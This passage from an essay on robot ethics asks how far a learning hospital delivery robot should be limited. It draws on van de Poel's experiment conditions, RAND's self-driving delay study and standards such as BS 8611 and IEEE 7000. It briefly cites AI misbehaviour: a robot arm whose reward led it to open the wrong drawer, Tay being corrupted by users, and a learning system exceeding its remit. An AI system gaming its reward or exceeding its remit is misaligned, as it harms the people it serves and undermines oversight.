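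All three arguments depend on what counts as a reasonable cost or a small burden, so they support limits without showing how strict the limits should be.

### Conditions for a responsible experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel regards the release of any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he asks when such experiments are acceptable. He argues that informed consent, the usual starting point in medical research, works badly for new technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone at risk, and nobody can inform them of dangers that are still unknown. Individual consent would also give each person a veto. If a hospital has 300 patients and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 99.8 per cent.

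Van de Poel therefore went back to the broader principles behind consent. He compared three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule) and sorted their requirements under four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice. He then adapted the requirements for technology into 16 conditions. The right-hand column below applies them to the delivery robot.

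| Condition | What it could mean in the hospital |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | The manufacturer has already used simulation and a closed test area |
| Monitoring that respects privacy | The robot records close passes but blurs faces |
| Ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment | Any nurse can stop a robot, and the hospital can end the trial without the manufacturer's agreement |
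| Reasonable containment of risks | Low speed, a safety filter and a padded body |
| Gradual expansion | One quiet ward comes first |
| Flexibility, without lock-in | The contract lets the hospital change supplier or go back to trolleys |
| No loss of resilience | Enough porters remain to make every urgent delivery if the robots stop |
| Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Nurses spend less time fetching linen |
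| Clear responsibilities | Named people approve updates, check records and order a stop |
| Informed subjects | Patients get a leaflet, and a light shows when a robot is learning |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | A public health authority approves the trial |
| Influence for the subjects | Patients and porters help to choose routes and speeds |
| A right to withdraw | Patients can ask for robots near them to stop learning |
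| Exclusion, protection or special benefit for vulnerable people | The robot doesn't explore near anyone on crutches |
| A fair distribution of hazards and benefits | The wards that host the trial also get the quicker deliveries |
| Reversible harm, or compensation | Insurance pays without proof of fault |

In this scheme, public approval replaces individual consent. Van de Poel recognises that a majority could use it to sacrifice a few people, and relies on the rights to influence and withdraw, and on the justice conditions, to prevent this. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to workers. The hospital's porters and nurses have a claim to the same protection as its patients. They spend far more time near the robots than most patients do, and may find it harder to refuse.

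Schiaffonati applied the 16 conditions to robots that search for disaster victims. Victims under rubble can't read a consent form, so Schiaffonati suggests using lights and sounds to announce the robot and asking former victims to help plan the experiments. Conscious victims should be able to refuse to be carried by a robot. These conditions are easier to meet in a hospital, where staff can speak to most patients beforehand.

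The right to withdraw is still difficult to honour. The robot would have to identify patients to recognise those who had withdrawn, which conflicts with their privacy. An anonymous tag on a wristband would solve this, and the robot could switch to a frozen policy whenever it detected one. But the patient would still meet the robot, and avoiding it altogether would require a corridor without robots.

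Protecting vulnerable people can also make a robot worse at dealing with them. If people on crutches withdraw, or the hospital excludes them, the robot's records will lack data on them, just as they do on unsteady patients who avoid a corridor. Van de Poel's condition allows the hospital to give these patients extra protection instead of excluding them. The hospital could let the robot collect recordings near them while it uses a slow, frozen policy, and let it try new manoeuvres only with volunteers in the test area.

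The condition on benefits seems too lenient for this case. Van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because people rarely know enough about a new technology to weigh its benefits against its risks. That makes sense at the start, but after 30,000 hours on a quiet ward the hospital will know roughly how much time the robots save and how often they cause harm, and it should compare the two before expanding the trial.

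### The cost of delay

Strict limits can lead to more deaths if they delay a machine that is safer than the people it replaces. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, estimated this effect for self-driving cars by comparing early and late release under 500 sets of assumptions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes an example of early release and one of late release.

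In the early scenario, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the late scenario, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80 per cent of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

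Early release saved more lives in the short term under most of the assumptions. According to the summary of the full study, waiting never reduced deaths in the long term. The totals were similar at best, and in the worst case waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's model calculates deaths from its users' assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve. RAND explains that the model doesn't predict either rate, so these figures are not forecasts. One important assumption is that cars improve faster when they drive more miles. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles and said that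 this had no influence on the work.

The argument can even support releasing a robot that starts out slightly worse than people. Suppose porters cause one harmful event in 20,000 hours of deliveries. The fleet of 100 robots works 876,000 hours a year, and porters doing that work would cause about 44 events. Robots that were 10 per cent worse would cause about 48. If their year on the wards meant that a version 90 per cent safer than porters arrived a year sooner, about 39 later events would be prevented. Early release would clearly reduce the total harm, but about four more people would be harmed in the first year for the sake of others. The fairness argument applies to this trade-off, which is hard to defend if the robots could have learned the same things in a test area.

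Showing that a robot is slightly safer than people is also very difficult. Even if the hospital knew the porters' rate exactly, it would need to run robots that were 10 per cent safer for about 12 million hours to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were safer at all. That would take the fleet nearly 14 years. If the robots were 90 per cent safer, it would take about 40 days. A hospital that wants to release robots as soon as they are just better than porters therefore can't know when they are.

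Self-driving cars have the same problem. RAND noted in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell whether one was safer than a human driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, still complain that public crash reports leave out the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

Although the RAND study is a strong argument against demanding perfection, it gives little reason to oppose limits on how robots learn. Cars can gather experience while their policy stays fixed between updates. A low speed limit or a ban on random exploration needn't delay release, and may allow it sooner. Delay also matters less for some machines than for others. If a hospital's robots deliver only linen, the hospital loses mainly staff time from an extra six months of testing.

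### Learner drivers and trainee surgeons

Society lets new drivers and surgeons practise dangerous skills on the public, but under certain safeguards. Only some of these safeguards work for robots, so it may be consistent to accept human learners and still forbid robots to learn in the same way.

| Safeguard | Learner driver | Trainee surgeon | Robot learning on a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice away from the public | Empty car parks | Models and simulators | Simulation and dummies, as far as they are realistic |
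| Easy tasks first | Quiet streets before motorways | Stitching before major operations | Basement corridors before busy wards |
| A visible warning | A sign on the car in many countries | An explanation before the operation | A light or sign on the robot |
| A supervisor who can take over | An instructor, often with a second brake pedal | A senior surgeon at the table | A person with a stop button, who may not see the mistake coming |
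| A test before working alone | A short drive with an examiner | Years of assessed operations | Thousands of hours, some of which an update can invalidate |
| A personal stake | The driver could die in a crash | The surgeon has a career and a conscience | None |

The first three safeguards work about as well for robots as for people. Supervision is less reliable for robots, because instructors know which mistakes to expect from people, having been beginners themselves, but can't anticipate a robot's mistakes in the same way. A robot may drive perfectly for a week and then fail to recognise someone in a patterned dressing gown.

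A driving test can be short because the examiner can assume, for example, that a teenager who stops for a cyclist in a blue jacket will also stop for one in yellow. Testers can't assume this of a neural network, so a robot that uses one needs a much longer test. People also keep most of their old skills while learning new ones, but a robot may not after an update.

A bad habit in a policy shared by 100 robots can also affect far more people than a learner driver's bad habit, which endangers only those around one car. But a fleet can learn a lesson once. Suppose each trainee surgeon makes two avoidable mistakes while learning an operation, and a hospital trains ten surgeons a year. Patients will suffer 20 such mistakes every year that the training continues. A new robot, however, can start with everything the older robots have learned. This is the best reason to let robots learn at all, and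 it favours having a few closely supervised robots do the learning and copying the results to the rest, instead of letting every robot experiment on its own ward.

### Robots that cannot adapt

Strict limits might also make a robot more dangerous by preventing it from adjusting to events nobody foresaw. Lin and colleagues warn that a robot with rigid rules may perform badly in such cases, or even do "horrible things, precisely because it is rule-bound". A delivery robot that must always keep to the left, for example, might drive into a patient who has collapsed against the left-hand wall.

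Learning on the job wouldn't help that patient, because a robot learns from an event only after it has happened. The first person to face a new kind of danger will be with a robot that hasn't yet adapted to it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a robot relying on its own experience will probably also perform poorly when that experience is insufficient. The patient needs a robot that already responds well to unfamiliar situations, for example by stopping and calling a nurse.

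The objection is stronger for slow changes, such as worn brakes or a newly polished floor. A robot that can't adjust its braking distance will become less safe every week. A hospital can allow this kind of learning within tested limits. It can also let the robot become more cautious immediately, but require approval before it becomes less cautious. That rule needs exceptions, because a robot that brakes more and more readily may end up stopping in front of fire doors.

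### Limiting a robot and teaching it morality

Limiting what a learning robot can do is different from teaching it right from wrong, though people sometimes confuse the two. A speed limit restricts the robot whatever it has learned, even if it has no concept of harm, whereas moral teaching is meant to change how it chooses. Suppose the delivery robot is carrying medicine to a patient in cardiac arrest. A robot with a fixed limit of 0.6 m/s will keep to it, while one that weighs moral considerations might go faster, which could save the patient or injure someone in the corridor. The hospital can decide this beforehand by setting a separate limit for emergencies and having staff clear the way, so the robot doesn't need to make a moral judgement.

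Lin and colleagues distinguish *operational morality*, where designers foresee a robot's choices and program suitable responses, from *functional morality*, where the robot itself assesses moral considerations. They argue that robots will need functional morality as they become more independent and their surroundings more complicated, and they describe three ways to build it.

The rule-based, or top-down, approach turns an ethical theory into a program. The best-known rules are Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Lin and colleagues show how easily this law fails. A criminal could have one robot place dynamite, another attach a cord and a third light it, so that none of them had enough information to identify the harm. A robot that strictly followed the clause about inaction might spend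 all its time preventing small risks and never do its job. It might also attack a medic holding a knife over a wounded soldier.

A top-down robot could instead follow utilitarianism and choose whatever action does the most good overall. This avoids conflicts between rules, but the robot would have to predict how every option would affect everyone, and might not finish in time to act.

The learned, or bottom-up, approach uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the robot for good behaviour, much as one would teach a child. A robot taught this way can handle situations that no rule covers. But the approach works best with a single clear goal, and the robot may be unable to explain its choices. Designers still have to decide what to reward. Lin and colleagues considered the learning methods of 2008 too crude to teach a robot morality. The methods have improved greatly since then, but rewards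 can still produce the wrong behaviour, as they did with the robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer.

Lin and colleagues prefer a hybrid in which fixed rules set the robot's goals and the robot learns only how to achieve them. A military robot could never rewrite the laws of war or its rules of engagement, for example, but could learn better ways of carrying out its orders. The delivery robot might have fixed rules to avoid touching people and keep fire doors clear, but learn which routes are quickest.

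This is a sensible division, but fixed goals don't guarantee safe methods. The imaginary robot dog kept its goal of performing well, but its gallop still injured a child. Goals also have to be precise. Lin and colleagues note that a robot can't follow an instruction to minimise civilian casualties until somebody decides how many are too many, and "keep the risk to patients low" is no clearer. A hybrid robot therefore still needs a separate limit on its actions, such as a safety filter.

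Alaieri and Vellino reach a similar conclusion by considering trust. They argue that people can trust a robot's ethical decisions only if they know which principles it applies, can predict how it will apply them, and can get an explanation afterwards. Robots that learn their principles from experience may meet none of these conditions. AlphaGo's developers found it hard to explain the program's mistakes, or its best moves, in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, soon began making racist and sexist remarks because some users had set out to corrupt it. Alaieri and Vellino therefore recommend letting robots learn only within fixed rules that reliably prevent catastrophic failures.

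The argument relies on rules being easier to understand than learned behaviour, which is only partly true. "Stop for anyone who cannot step aside" is a clear rule, but the robot would probably need a neural network to recognise who can't step aside. If it mistakes a patient on crutches for a porter, it will apply the rule as written and still hit the patient. Its explanation ("the person could step aside") would be easy to understand but wrong. Rules are more predictable when they depend on simple measurements, such as speed or distance.

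Alaieri and Vellino also think that a robot that forms its own principles through experience should bear responsibility for its actions. This is the weakest part of their paper. They report the worry that shifting responsibility away from makers and users could encourage people to build dangerous robots. A robot also can't compensate anyone, and it is unclear what punishing it would achieve.

Predictable limits have a more practical advantage for a hospital. If a robot always stops at least 80 centimetres from people, staff can tell patients this, and patients can plan their movements around it. They couldn't rely in the same way on a robot that used its own moral judgement, even if its judgement was usually good.

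### What voluntary ethical standards add

Manufacturers can also follow ethical standards that no law requires. *BS 8611:2023* (2023), from the British Standards Institution, is a guide to designing and using robots ethically. It covers ethical hazards, which it describes as broader than physical hazards because they include psychological and social harm. Physical safety requirements are left to other standards.

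The first edition, from 2016, lists a self-learning system that exceeds its remit as one of these hazards. A delivery robot that began choosing which patients get their medicine first would be an example, even if it never touched anyone. According to the trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, the clause on risk assessment has a separate part on learning robots, and designers should consider every group of people or animals a new robot is likely to affect. In a hospital, that would include patients and visitors as well as the staff who operate the robot.

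BSI withdrew and replaced that edition on 27 March 2023. The revision updated the table of hazards and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks. DIN's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), an entry in the German standards catalogue, lists the 2023 edition as current, priced from €282.70. A manufacturer can easily afford that, but a patients' group that wants to check a hospital's claims may not be able to.

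The engineering association IEEE has published a series of ethical standards numbered from 7000. The first, IEEE 7000-2021, sets out a process for identifying the values of the people a system affects and turning them into design requirements. IEEE 7001-2021 defines measurable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. IEEE 7009-2024, which covers fail-safe design, is the most directly relevant to a robot that has learned something dangerous.

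IEEE 7000 is most useful when designers can anticipate a problem. Schiaffonati criticizes an earlier IEEE document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, on the grounds that anticipation is not enough for technologies with little operating experience. A manufacturer could consult patients carefully, record that they value personal space, and still sell a robot that gradually learns to pass them too closely. The standards on transparency and fail-safe design would help more then, because they could make the change easier to detect and stop.

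There is little evidence of how much difference these standards make. International standards bodies adopted IEEE 7000 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 in 2022, which shows that they accept the process but not that robot manufacturers use it. There seems to be no published comparison of injuries or complaints between robots built to these standards and other robots. A hospital that wants a binding commitment can write specific requirements into its purchase contract, such as a list of tasks the robot may not take on by itself and a right to inspect what the robot has learned.
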